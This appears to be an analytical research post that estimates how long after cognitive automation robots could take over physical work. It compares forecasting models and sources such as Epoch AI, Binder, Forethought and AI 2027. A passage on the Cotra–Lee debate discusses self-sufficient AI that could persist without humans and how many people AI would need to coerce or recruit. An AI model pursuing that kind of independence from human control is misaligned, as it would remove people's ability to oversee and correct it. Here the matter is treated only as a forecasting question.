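Epoch AI examined how past surges in demand affected production. American fighter plane production, for example, grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation and nearly tripled each year during it. In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, a surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year. A similar surge would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so production would double about every five to seven months.

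That range leaves out some extremes. The growth factor for small military drones rose only about 1.2 times after the war in Ukraine began, while American synthetic rubber went from no growth to more than quadrupling each year. Even with wartime pressure and huge government funding, the rubber industry took four years to build.

Most robot parts are unlikely to run short. Manufacturers make about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Epoch AI's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of these a year, so

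3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

even if every planetary reducer went into a humanoid. A second type, which is common in elbows, gives the same limit. Epoch AI expects current expansion plans to roughly quadruple the supply of reducers by 2030, and thinks that a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. Reducers need much less precision than computer chips and don't require clean rooms.

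The design of the hand affects this limit. Epoch AI's typical humanoid has fairly simple hands, but Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each. If most manufacturers copied Tesla's hand design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, though the ones in fingers are smaller and may come from different production lines. If simple grippers are good enough, as Binder argues, using them would make robots easier to design and to build in large numbers.

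Factories also take time to build. With unlimited money, a manufacturer could build one in China in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. These numbers are large but within reach of the world's car industry.

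Epoch AI's figures are for yearly production, but the end of the lag depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose humanoid production reaches 7.5 million a year three years after the surge begins, then doubles every year. The fleet would reach 100 million a little over six years after the surge began, and a billion after about nine and a half. If production instead stayed at 7.5 million a year, the fleet would take about 16 years to reach 100 million. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to a fleet of that size. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different assumptions about whether production keeps doubling after the first few years.

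### When machines make the machines

Binder uses a different method to estimate how quickly production could grow once robots do the work. Part 1 of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The calculation keeps today's production methods, replaces workers with robots and computers, and asks how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In symbols,

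x = A·x + g·B·x + D·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A·x is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into cars. B·x is the stock of machines and buildings they need, so g·B·x is how much they must add to that stock each year to grow at rate g, and D·x replaces what wears out. The answer is the highest g that some mix of industries can sustain.

With only one industry, the equation becomes

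g = (1 − a − d) / b

If each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, 40 cents are left for growth. If it takes 70 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 a year and double in about 1.2 years. These numbers are illustrative, but Binder gets almost the same result from tables covering 398 industries. More realistic assumptions give slower growth.

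| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

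Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If robots cost ten times as much, and replacing workers also takes ten times as much computing power, the doubling time in the first row rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant. The increase doesn't prevent rapid growth, but it would add about nine years over ten doublings.

These doubling times describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so growth is slower at first. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates the shift to the right mix, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Binder uses energy production as the main measure of progress because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. At today's operating hours, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles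 again after another 1.9. Running everything day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction times bring it back up to about four.

The number of robots grows faster because it starts near zero and making robots takes only a small share of industry. The simulation reaches about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, if factories run day and night. Twenty million robots working around the clock would match the hours of about 88 million full-time employees. That is a lot of labour for an economy the size of the United States, but in the simulation much of it goes into building more industry rather than taking over existing jobs. The simulation also assumes the technology is mature from the start. Binder acknowledges that investors may need time to react and that the first automated building projects may be slow.

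Input-output tables can also hide a shortage of a single part. The simulation uses only 71 industries, so reducers make up a tiny share of a much larger category. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader asks whether the most advanced computer chips could be a bottleneck. Binder doubts it, because chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but hasn't investigated in detail and accepts that a larger category could hide the problem. Epoch AI's list of parts is therefore a useful check on the first few years, while Binder's tables are more useful for later years, when energy and metals matter more than reducers.

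### Learning by doing

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. They waste fewer parts, find cheaper suppliers and buy faster machines. The robot company Figure reports in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that it can now make one robot an hour, and that its biggest difficulties were speeding up each step and making fewer faulty units. It had to check hundreds of suppliers before it could rely on the parts they sent.

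Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. Increasing production a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would bring the price down to roughly $11,000. Todd mentions a range of 5% to 40% for other industries, and at 5% the price would be about $60,000. At 40%, it would be about $600, which is surely less than the materials would cost, so costs can't keep falling that fast for ten doublings.

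Forethought's analysis combines learning by doing with robots building robots. It first estimates how long the number of robots would take to double once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies.

In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of equipment and buildings they owned, so by one estimate they would need about two years to produce as much value as those assets were worth. Forethought thinks continuous operation and better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

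The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. If it does the work of six American manual workers who each earn $40,000 a year, it produces $240,000 of value a year and pays back its $100,000 price in five months. But that price is based on using existing factories. Having to build new ones quickly raises the doubling time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one year.

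Forethought suggests a doubling time of about a year in its main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The world's robot population last took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Binder's similar result is not fully independent, since Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. One to two years seems a reasonable first guess, but the agreement between the two estimates doesn't justify high confidence in it.

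As robots get cheaper to make, the same factories and workers can make more of them. Forethought assumes that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. It has no reliable data on robots, so it uses data on other products. Costs in the electrical industries halved after production doubled two to five times, and the figure for the whole economy is about three doublings. Todd's 20% fall in cost per doubling also implies about three. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

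If that takes n doublings, and the first doubling would take D years without any learning, the time needed to multiply the number of robots by F is

T = n × D × (1 − F^(−1/n)) / ln(2)

Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, according to Forethought, so a thousandfold increase would mean a fleet of up to 100 million.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for a thousandfold increase if D is 1 year | If D is 2 years |
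|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 5 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The bottom row is too fast to believe. With D at one year, the robot population would double every nine hours by the end, and nobody can build a factory in that time. Even in the row for three doublings, the population doubles every five weeks by the end.

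Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how construction time limits growth. If new equipment takes τ years to install, and installed equipment would otherwise grow at rate a, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

When a is 0.8, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If equipment becomes five times as productive, the doubling time falls to two months without the delay but only to five with it. So with the delay, growth becomes only about three times faster. Learning by doing should therefore help a great deal at first and less once construction becomes the slowest step.

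Historical learning curves also include the effects of research, so adding one to a research production function would count some progress twice and make the lag too short.

### How investment shortens the lag

Learning by doing allows investment to shorten the lag even if AI researchers contribute nothing. In the example with n = 3 and D = 1, a thousandfold increase takes 3.9 years. If investors pay for three of the ten doublings before cognitive automation, the fleet is already eight times as large and the robots cost half as much to make. The remaining increase then takes 1.7 years, which shortens the lag by more than two years.

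Investment after cognitive automation helps too, though extra money has a smaller effect than one might expect. Binder's simplest model imagines a fully automated group of factories that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of the ordinary economy's output each year. If v is the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, the time until the new factories produce as much as the old economy is

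t = ln(1 + g × v / s) / g

When investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical equipment and buildings, this takes about five years. When they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The difference is small because the automated factories soon produce most of their own equipment.

Spending more money can't remove every limit on how fast humanoid production grows. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that production might grow about tenfold a year if governments treated humanoids as the key to winning a war. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids in 2030 implies growth of roughly three- to fourfold a year, from about 200,000 at the end of 2027. Three years of tenfold growth from that base would give 200 million a year, far more than Epoch AI thinks the supply of reducers could support. Wartime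 governments could convert factories that already made engines and car bodies, but few factories already make precision reducers.

A fixed-lag model leaves out all of these effects. Binder's estimates assume that AI arrives today. If it arrives later, Binder expects millions of robots to be at work already and a larger industry to be ready to make more. Ordinary commercial growth would then shorten the build-out.

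### Which delays overlap

Binder expects most of the design work to happen during the build-out. Companies could install robots with a reasonable mix of strength and dexterity, see where they fail, and improve the next version. The AI systems operating the robots could report what went wrong and suggest changes. Meanwhile, people could do the tasks that the first robots can't.

Suppose good enough robots take three years to design and a large fleet takes six years to build. If manufacturers wait for the final design, the total is nine years. If they can start with a design that is ready after one year, and improve it as they go, the total falls to seven. Even if AI finished the final design in two years instead of three, the total would still be seven, because manufacturers would still start building after one year and need six years to build the fleet.

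How much design and production can overlap depends on what changes. A company can send new control software to robots that are already working, and it may be able to replace a gripper without replacing the arm. It can also put up factory buildings, train workers and order more motors before the design is final. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers would spend much of the first year after a surge in demand adding capacity, which would give designers some time to work without further delaying production.

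A completely new kind of actuator would be more disruptive. If one of ARIA's projects found a good replacement for gearboxes, it could remove the shortage of reducers, but factories would have to replace equipment they had only just installed. Companies that expected such a breakthrough soon might also hesitate to invest in reducers. Durability tests are also hard to overlap with production, since a manufacturer that builds a million robots before testing them for long enough may have to repair the same fault in all of them.

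The hardware dispute also affects how much robot design and mass production can overlap. If Binder is right that the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering, manufacturers can start early and improve the robots as they build them. If useful robots need a sense of touch that nobody yet knows how to make, much of the mass production has to wait for the research. Industry could also get robots before the rest of the economy does, with factories filling up with simple robots while laboratories are still working on a hand that can safely lift a patient or find a loose wire behind a wall.

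## How each structure changes the length and sensitivity of the lag

Suppose that when cognitive automation arrives, robots are still 20 years of research, at the pre-automation pace, from being able to do nearly all manual work. A fixed-lag model and a research-output model can both start from this assumption and give very different forecasts. The numbers in this comparison illustrate how the models behave and are not predictions of when robots will arrive.

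### The same 20 years in both structures

A fixed-lag modeller enters the 20 years directly, so the robotics lag is 20 years. In a research-output model, let research input jump tenfold (m = 10) and then grow at a rate g of 0.5, or about 65% a year. Let k, the benefit of adding researchers in parallel, be 0.5. With 20 years of research remaining (L0), the earlier lag formula gives

L = ln(1 + k × g × L0 / m^k) / (k × g) = ln(1 + 5 / 3.16) / 0.25 = 3.8 years

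If robots were 40 years of research away, the fixed lag would double to 40 years, but the research-output lag would rise only to 5.7 years.

The fixed lag is proportional to the remaining research because each year of work takes a year. In the research-output model, robotics keeps speeding up during the lag. The first 20 years of work take 3.8 years, and by then robotics is advancing about eight times faster than at the old pace, so the next 20 take only 1.9 years. When much more research remains, the lag grows roughly logarithmically, and each further doubling of the remaining research adds a little under 2.8 years.

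This depends on research input continuing to grow. With the same tenfold jump and no growth afterwards, 20 years of research would take 6.3 years and 40 years would take 12.6. AI would still shorten the lag, but the lag would again be proportional to the amount of work.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what else matters.

| Change | Fixed lag | Research-output lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 years | 3.8 years |
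| Twice as much research remaining | 40 years | 5.7 years |
| Research input jumps 5-fold instead of 10-fold | 20 years | 4.7 years |
| Growth rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 20 years | 4.7 years |
| k of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 20 years | 7.0 years |

Halving k has the largest effect on the research-output lag because it weakens both the initial jump and the later growth. Davidson ran a similar test on the Full Takeoff Model, moving each setting from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The penalty for parallel research ranked third, behind two settings for how much computing power AI needs. Those two probably ranked so high because they are so uncertain. Davidson thinks AI that can do all cognitive tasks could need anywhere from ten to a hundred million times as much computing power as AI that can do 20% of them.

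If the remaining robotics research could take anywhere from 5 to 160 years at the pre-automation pace, the fixed lag has the same range, while the research-output lag ranges from 1.3 to 10.5 years. A forecaster who is very unsure how hard robotics is can therefore still get a fairly narrow forecast from a research-output model, but only if they are confident about k and g.

That confidence would be hard to justify for g, which depends on AI progress outside robotics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI research can keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff, and the research does keep accelerating in 49% of the simulations. A constant growth rate of 0.5 could therefore be much too low or much too high.

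### When experiments hold research back

The 3.8-year lag also assumes that tests on real robots keep up with the growth in AI labour. If the number of tests stays the same, the earlier caps on research input of 11 and 1.8 give

20 / 11^0.5 = 6.0 years

20 / 1.8^0.5 = 14.9 years

The cap depends on r, which measures how well AI labour can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses r = −0.2 to illustrate a similar cap on AI software research, where computing power is the scarce input. Davidson's best guess for tasks in the economy is −0.5. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about −1. Those estimates come from differences in the people doing the research, so they may not apply to replacing robot tests with AI.

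The table below gives the lag for each value, with experiments weighted at 0.3 as before.

| AI labour | r = −0.2 | r = −0.5 | r = −1 | r = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 times as much | 9.5 years | 10.4 years | 12.2 years | 14.9 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.1 years | 6.4 years | 11.0 years | 14.8 years |
| Unlimited | 1.0 year | 6.0 years | 11.0 years | 14.8 years |

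With r at −2, going from ten times as much AI labour to an unlimited amount shortens the lag by about a month, so a forecaster could use a fixed lag of 15 years and ignore AI labour with almost no loss of accuracy. The lag is again proportional to the remaining research, so 40 years of research would take about 30 years.

Even then, twice as many robot tests would cut the lag from 14.8 years to 10.5, which a fixed-lag model would miss.

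### What happens if cognitive automation comes later

Pass-through is the number of years that the date of physical automation moves when the date of cognitive automation moves by one year. It is one in a model with a constant lag. It is zero if a forecaster picks the two dates independently, say 2032 for cognitive work and 2045 for physical work, and does not change the second after revising the first.

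A research-output model usually gives something in between. Human researchers improve robots before cognitive automation, so a later start leaves AI with less to do. Let T_human be the date when human researchers alone would finish the job, and let S be a constant research speed-up after cognitive automation. Then

T_physical = T_cognitive + (T_human − T_cognitive) / S

which is the same as

T_physical = (1 − 1/S) × T_cognitive + (1/S) × T_human

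If cognitive automation speeds up the remaining robotics research by a factor of S, the date of physical automation is a weighted average of the date of cognitive automation and the date when human researchers alone would finish. Pass-through, the fraction of a delay in cognitive automation that carries over to physical automation, is 1 − 1/S. Suppose human researchers alone would finish in 2060, and S is 5. If cognitive automation comes in 2030, the remaining 30 years of work take six, and the robots arrive in 2036. If it comes in 2040, the remaining 20 years take four, and the robots arrive in 2044. The ten-year delay in cognitive automation delays the robots by eight years, and the lag falls from six years to four.

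Benjamin Jones's formulas give values of S for research in which AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it can do. His main examples set the bottleneck at −1 and assume that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment. Laboratories can move their budgets towards whatever tasks remain, which is why his speed-ups can be larger than those behind the previous table. Applied to the same 2060 date, they give these lags:

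| Work that infinitely capable AI does | S | Lag from 2030 | Lag from 2040 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the research work machines do now | 1.44 | 20.8 years | 13.9 years | 0.31 |
| All of the research work machines do now | 2.25 | 13.3 years | 8.9 years | 0.56 |
| All of that and 25% of human research tasks | 4 | 7.5 years | 5.0 years | 0.75 |
| All of that and 50% of human research tasks | 9 | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 0.89 |
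| All of that and 90% of human research tasks | 225 | 0.1 years | 0.1 years | 1.00 |

After cognitive automation, AI could do most of what human researchers do, which suggests using the rows near the bottom of the table. But those rows also treat existing research equipment as infinitely productive, and a test that requires bending a robot finger a million times would still take a million bends. Jones expects only modest acceleration in fields where experiments are a large share of the work, and robotics may be one of them.

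A severe bottleneck therefore makes the lag insensitive to the amount of AI labour but sensitive to the date of cognitive automation. With r at −2 and unlimited AI labour, S is only 1.35, so more AI labour barely changes the lag, as in a fixed-lag model. But pass-through is 0.26, so a ten-year delay to cognitive automation delays robots by only 2.6 years. A constant lag might therefore give the right date for robots if cognitive automation arrives in 2030, but a date more than seven years too late if it arrives in 2040.

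When research keeps accelerating, pass-through depends on its speed at the end of the lag. An extra year of human research before the lag leaves AI with one less human-year of work to do at that final speed. In the 3.8-year example, the final speed-up is 8.2, so the lag shortens by 1/8.2 of a year and pass-through is 1 − 1/8.2, or 0.88.

The speed-up, S, may also depend on when cognitive automation arrives. Davidson warns that if advanced AI needs very little computing power to train, there may not be enough computing power to run the number of copies that would greatly accelerate research. Early AI researchers could therefore be scarce. If S were 5 with cognitive automation in 2030 but 10 with it in 2040, robots would arrive in 2036 or 2042 respectively, and pass-through over the decade would fall to 0.6.

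### Why the reason for a delay matters

A model with fixed difficulty thresholds can have almost any pass-through from delays in cognitive automation to delays in robotics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives an example in which cognitive automation is 11.5 years away and robotics is 92.1 years away. Three different changes to that example each delay cognitive automation by 11.5 years, but they have very different effects on the robotics date.

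| Reason for the delay | Cognitive automation | Physical automation | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much computing power at the start | 23.0 years | 103.6 years | 1 |
| Cognitive work ten times harder, physical work unchanged | 23.0 years | 92.1 years | 0 |
| Computing power grows half as fast | 23.0 years | 184.2 years | 8 |

In the last case, slower growth affects the whole 92 years, so a modest delay to cognitive automation becomes a very long delay to robots. A forecaster using thresholds has to decide why cognitive automation would come later before estimating how that would affect when robots arrive.

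Research-output models have a milder form of the same problem. A recession that slowed AI would probably also cut spending on human robotics research and delay T_human. If both dates were ten years later, robots would also arrive ten years later, whatever the value of S. If the delay instead came from a difficulty specific to language models, human roboticists could carry on, and the 1 − 1/S formula would apply.

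Pass-through also determines how much the uncertainty about AI's arrival date affects the forecast for robots. Binder points out that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" by comparison. That is reasonable if pass-through is high. With S at 5 and T_human at 2060, the 20-year range for AI becomes a 16-year range for robots, from 2036 to 2052. With S at 1.35, the range for robots is only five years, from 2052 to 2057. Finding out how fast human robotics research is going would then be more useful than refining the AI forecast.

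### A minimum time for building the fleet

Suppose the build-out takes six years, roughly the time needed to produce a fleet of 100 million in the earlier example. The effect on the lag depends on how much research manufacturers need before they can start.

| Research speed-up | Building starts at once | Building starts after a quarter of the research | Building starts after all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
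| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| 5 | 6 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 6 years | 6.5 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 6 years | 6.1 years | 6.2 years |

If manufacturers can start at once and add improvements as they go, faster research stops shortening the lag once the research finishes within six years, which takes a speed-up of about 3.3. If they need a quarter of the research first, raising the speed-up from 5 to 100 saves about a year. If they need all of it first, the same increase saves almost four years. Whether AI makes robotics research ten or a hundred times faster may therefore make little difference to the date.

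The six-year figure is uncertain. The production example started its annual doublings from 7.5 million humanoids a year, but Epoch AI considers only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable by that point. If production started at 1.5 million a year, reaching 100 million robots would take about eight and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, but they think AI could speed it up by designing the robots and managing the workers.

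If building starts only when cognitive automation arrives, and research no longer affects the timing, the fleet is ready six years later whatever the starting date, so pass-through is one. The research-output model then behaves like a fixed-lag model, this time because research is so fast.

But companies are already building robots, and a delay to cognitive automation would give them longer to expand. If production doubled every ten months before cognitive automation (the recent doubling time for four-legged robots) and every six months after it, a one-year delay would allow 1.2 doublings beforehand. Those doublings would have taken 0.6 years at the faster rate, so robots would arrive only 0.4 years later. Production couldn't keep doubling every ten months for long unless the robots became useful enough to find buyers, so for a long delay, 0.4 years per year of delay is probably too low.

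### AI help and investment that come early

AI already helps with some robotics research, although the examples so far have assumed that it starts contributing on a single date. Suppose partly capable AI doubles the pace of robotics research from 2027, and full cognitive automation then raises it to five times the human pace. With T_human still at 2060, cognitive automation in 2030 would bring robots in 2035.4 instead of 2036. Cognitive automation in 2040 would bring them in 2041.4 instead of 2044, a larger change because partly capable AI would have had 13 years to help rather than three.

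Pass-through in this example is 0.6 instead of 0.8. In general, if the early help multiplies the pace by P from a fixed date, pass-through is 1 − P/S. If the help instead begins three years before cognitive automation, whenever that is, pass-through stays at 0.8, because a delay then affects partly capable AI as well.

The robot-dog experiments of Ilie and colleagues give some support to the second version. The researchers attribute the rapid gains in programming the robot to general improvements in AI models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the models' robotics skills. If general progress slowed, AI's help with robotics would presumably slow too. The experiments don't provide a value for P, but a doubling is not an extreme assumption, since partly capable AI had a somewhat larger effect in Davidson's simulations of cognitive automation.

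Davidson also finds that a longer transition can reach full cognitive automation sooner. If the computing power needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between useful AI and fully capable AI means that useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up the remaining progress. The same could happen with robots. After ten years of AI that can write control code but not run a laboratory, less robotics research would remain than after a sudden jump to full cognitive automation.

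Money spent early has a similar effect. If extra funding for human researchers moved T_human from 2060 to 2050, and cognitive automation came in 2030, robots would arrive two years sooner with S at 5 and more than seven years sooner with S at 1.35. Human research done now is therefore most valuable if AI turns out to be a weak substitute for it. Test equipment may be an even better investment, because a laboratory that buys a hundred robots in 2028 can use them for AI-designed experiments in 2030.

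Robot production has responded to investment before. Epoch AI notes that robot arm output had levelled off until the expansion of Chinese manufacturing drove new growth in the 2010s. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have since undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600.

Investors are now putting large sums into humanoids. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Figure and 1X have each opened factories able to make about ten thousand a year and plan to reach a hundred thousand within a few years. Tesla talks of a million. Binder is sceptical, because Tesla has yet to deliver the ten thousand robots it promised for last year. Extending current production trends to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, which Epoch AI considers much more speculative than its projections for other robots. If even a tenth of them existed by then and did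 useful work, a good part of the build-out would come before the date many forecasts give for cognitive automation.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work in parallel, and says that people are already trying hard to do so. The more the two overlap, the less sense it makes to treat the robotics lag as starting only once cognitive work is automated.

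### Observations that could tell the structures apart

Past progress in robotics is weak evidence for choosing between the two models. If research input has grown steadily, a research-output model produces steady progress, and so does a fixed-lag model with a suitable growth rate. Their predictions differ only when research input changes sharply. That should happen around the time of cognitive automation, but forecasters would like to know which model is better before then.

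Laboratories could provide some evidence by varying robots and AI agents separately. Xiao and colleagues added both together, but another laboratory could keep eight robots and increase the agents from eight to eighty, then keep the agents fixed and add robots. If extra agents barely helped but extra robots did, r would be strongly negative, at least for that kind of research. Jones suggests a rougher test, asking whether progress in a field accelerated dramatically after an important research task became vastly easier. Roboticists could apply this test to simulation. If simulated trials became a thousand times cheaper and real robots improved only slightly faster, something else was limiting their progress.

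Reliability would be worth measuring. Lee thinks manufacturing costs become predictable once production is growing, but that the last steps in reliability remain hard to predict. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Researchers could record how long robots take to go from 90% to 99% success on a set of manual tasks, and then from 99% to 99.9%, as AI does more of the research. These times should shrink under a research-output model without a severe bottleneck, whereas a fixed-lag model implies that the extra AI labour won't affect them.

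Cotra would also want to know why robots don't have good hands. If companies have had no use for better ones, hands should improve quickly once control software can use them. If dozens of well-funded teams try and fail, the remaining research will take longer than Binder thinks.

Forecasters can reveal their assumptions by estimating the date of physical automation twice, first supposing that cognitive automation comes in 2030 and then that it comes in 2040. Estimates ten years apart imply that they assume a constant lag, while identical estimates imply that they assume AI makes no difference to robotics.

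| Structure | Most sensitive to | Least sensitive to | Pass-through | What should happen as AI research labour surges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number of years | The number chosen | AI labour and investment | 1 | Robotics keeps to its old timetable |
| Fixed difficulty thresholds | Growth of computing power | Robotics research | 0, 1 or 8 in the examples, depending on the cause | Robots improve in step with computing power |
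| Research output, with enough experiments | How much parallel research helps (k) | A halving of AI labour or its growth rate | 0.88 in the example | Reliability and cost improve faster within a few years |
| Research output, with scarce experiments | Number of experiments and amount of research remaining | Further AI labour | 0.26 in the example | Progress speeds up mainly where laboratories add robots and tests |
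| Research output, with a long build-out | Time needed to build the fleet, and any head start | Further research speed-up | 1 if building starts at cognitive automation, lower if it starts earlier | Good designs appear years before there are enough robots |

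## What published forecasts assume about the lag

Published forecasts rarely include an explicit robotics lag. Most give a date for one milestone, so readers have to infer when the forecaster expects cognitive automation. Two forecasters whose dates are decades apart may therefore disagree about robots or about AI, or they may just be dating different events.

### Self-sufficient AI in ten years or fifty

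Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep running and increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Both numbers are measured from the time of the debate, so neither is a robotics lag. Lee had earlier written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If it did, and he kept his median, the gap would be about 40 years. Cotra's forecast fits cognitive automation and everything after it into the same ten years, so the gap is presumably only a few years.

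Self-sufficiency is also a stricter test than physical automation. A single chipmaking step that still needed people would prevent it, and self-sufficiency requires know-how as well as capable robots. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a more capable AI could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

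The test is easier in other ways, because self-sufficient AI wouldn't need robots that can nurse patients or rewire old houses. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems would develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which might make ordinary robots unnecessary. Her ten-year figure is therefore not a forecast of when robots could do nursing or electrical work.

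Lee bases his estimate on past technologies. He has written about delivery robots and self-driving cars, and in his experience machines in the physical world always take longer than people expect, because companies have to raise capital, build factories, win regulatory approval and maintain everything. But these examples mostly concern the period after a machine basically works, and Lee allows only 10 to 20 years for that. His median estimate for the whole delay is 50 years, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years of research before anyone has a humanoid prototype that matches a human body. Delivery robots such as Starship's are weak evidence about how long that research will take.

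He argues that research could be slow because machines still can't match biology in some ways. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Human hands heal when cut, and may have other advantages that steel and plastic can't match. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take a new approach and decades of work. Clara Collier, who moderates the debate, mentions a reply to Brooks's similar argument about touch, which is that driverless cars have cameras worse than eyes but compensate with lidar and radar, and a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared.

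A research-output model can show how much of the 50 years depends on AI's contribution. Suppose human researchers would need 35 years to produce Lee's prototype, a large fleet would take another 15, and cognitive automation arrives in year 10. AI could then speed up the remaining 25 years of research.

| Research speed-up after year 10 | Prototype | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 35 | Year 50 |
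| 1.35, as with very scarce experiments | Year 28.5 | Year 43.5 |
| 5 | Year 15 | Year 30 |
| 100 | Year 10.3 | Year 25.3 |

Lee may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case the table includes it twice. Still, a fivefold speed-up would remove 20 of his 50 years. His forecast wouldn't be close to Cotra's, because the fleet would still take 15 years to build. She expects parallel automation, so much of the equipment would already exist when the best AI arrived. They would therefore disagree about the build-out even if they agreed about research.

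Lee and Cotra agree more closely on a weaker milestone, a society that AI runs by giving people instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. He expects it to require tens of millions of people, and Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI also takes tens of millions. She would like someone to track how many people AI needs as the number falls, since a few thousand people would be much easier to coerce or recruit than a million.

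Lee says he would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if they had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra says she would forecast later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

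### From AI researchers to robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a far shorter lag. In the scenario, a superhuman AI researcher appears in September 2027, and 300,000 copies of it think about 50 times as fast as people. They speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough computing power for all their experiments. By mid-2028, a successor far surpasses the best humans in every field.

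The robots follow almost at once. In the ending where the US and China keep racing, both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers build the factories while AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year even if they were self-sufficient, but trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster, and in late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete.

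The length of the lag depends on which of these events mark its start and end. In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month fifteen months after the superhuman researcher arrives and about six months after AI beats people in every field. Human obsolescence comes about a year and a half after AI beats people in every field. Faster research, investment, human labour and waived rules all contribute, so the scenario has the structure of a research-output model with a very quick build-out.

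The build-out is the least plausible part of *AI 2027*. In about one year, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Epoch AI's estimate for humanoids, which leaves out superintelligent management, was 5 to 10 million a year three years after a surge in demand. Even starting from the scenario's higher rate and doubling production annually, the zones would add only about 17 million robots during 2029. The total made after 2028 would reach 100 million in late 2031, or in late 2030 if production doubled every six months. People in the scenario are therefore obsolete in the sense that machines could do their work better, but there are not yet enough machines to do all of it.

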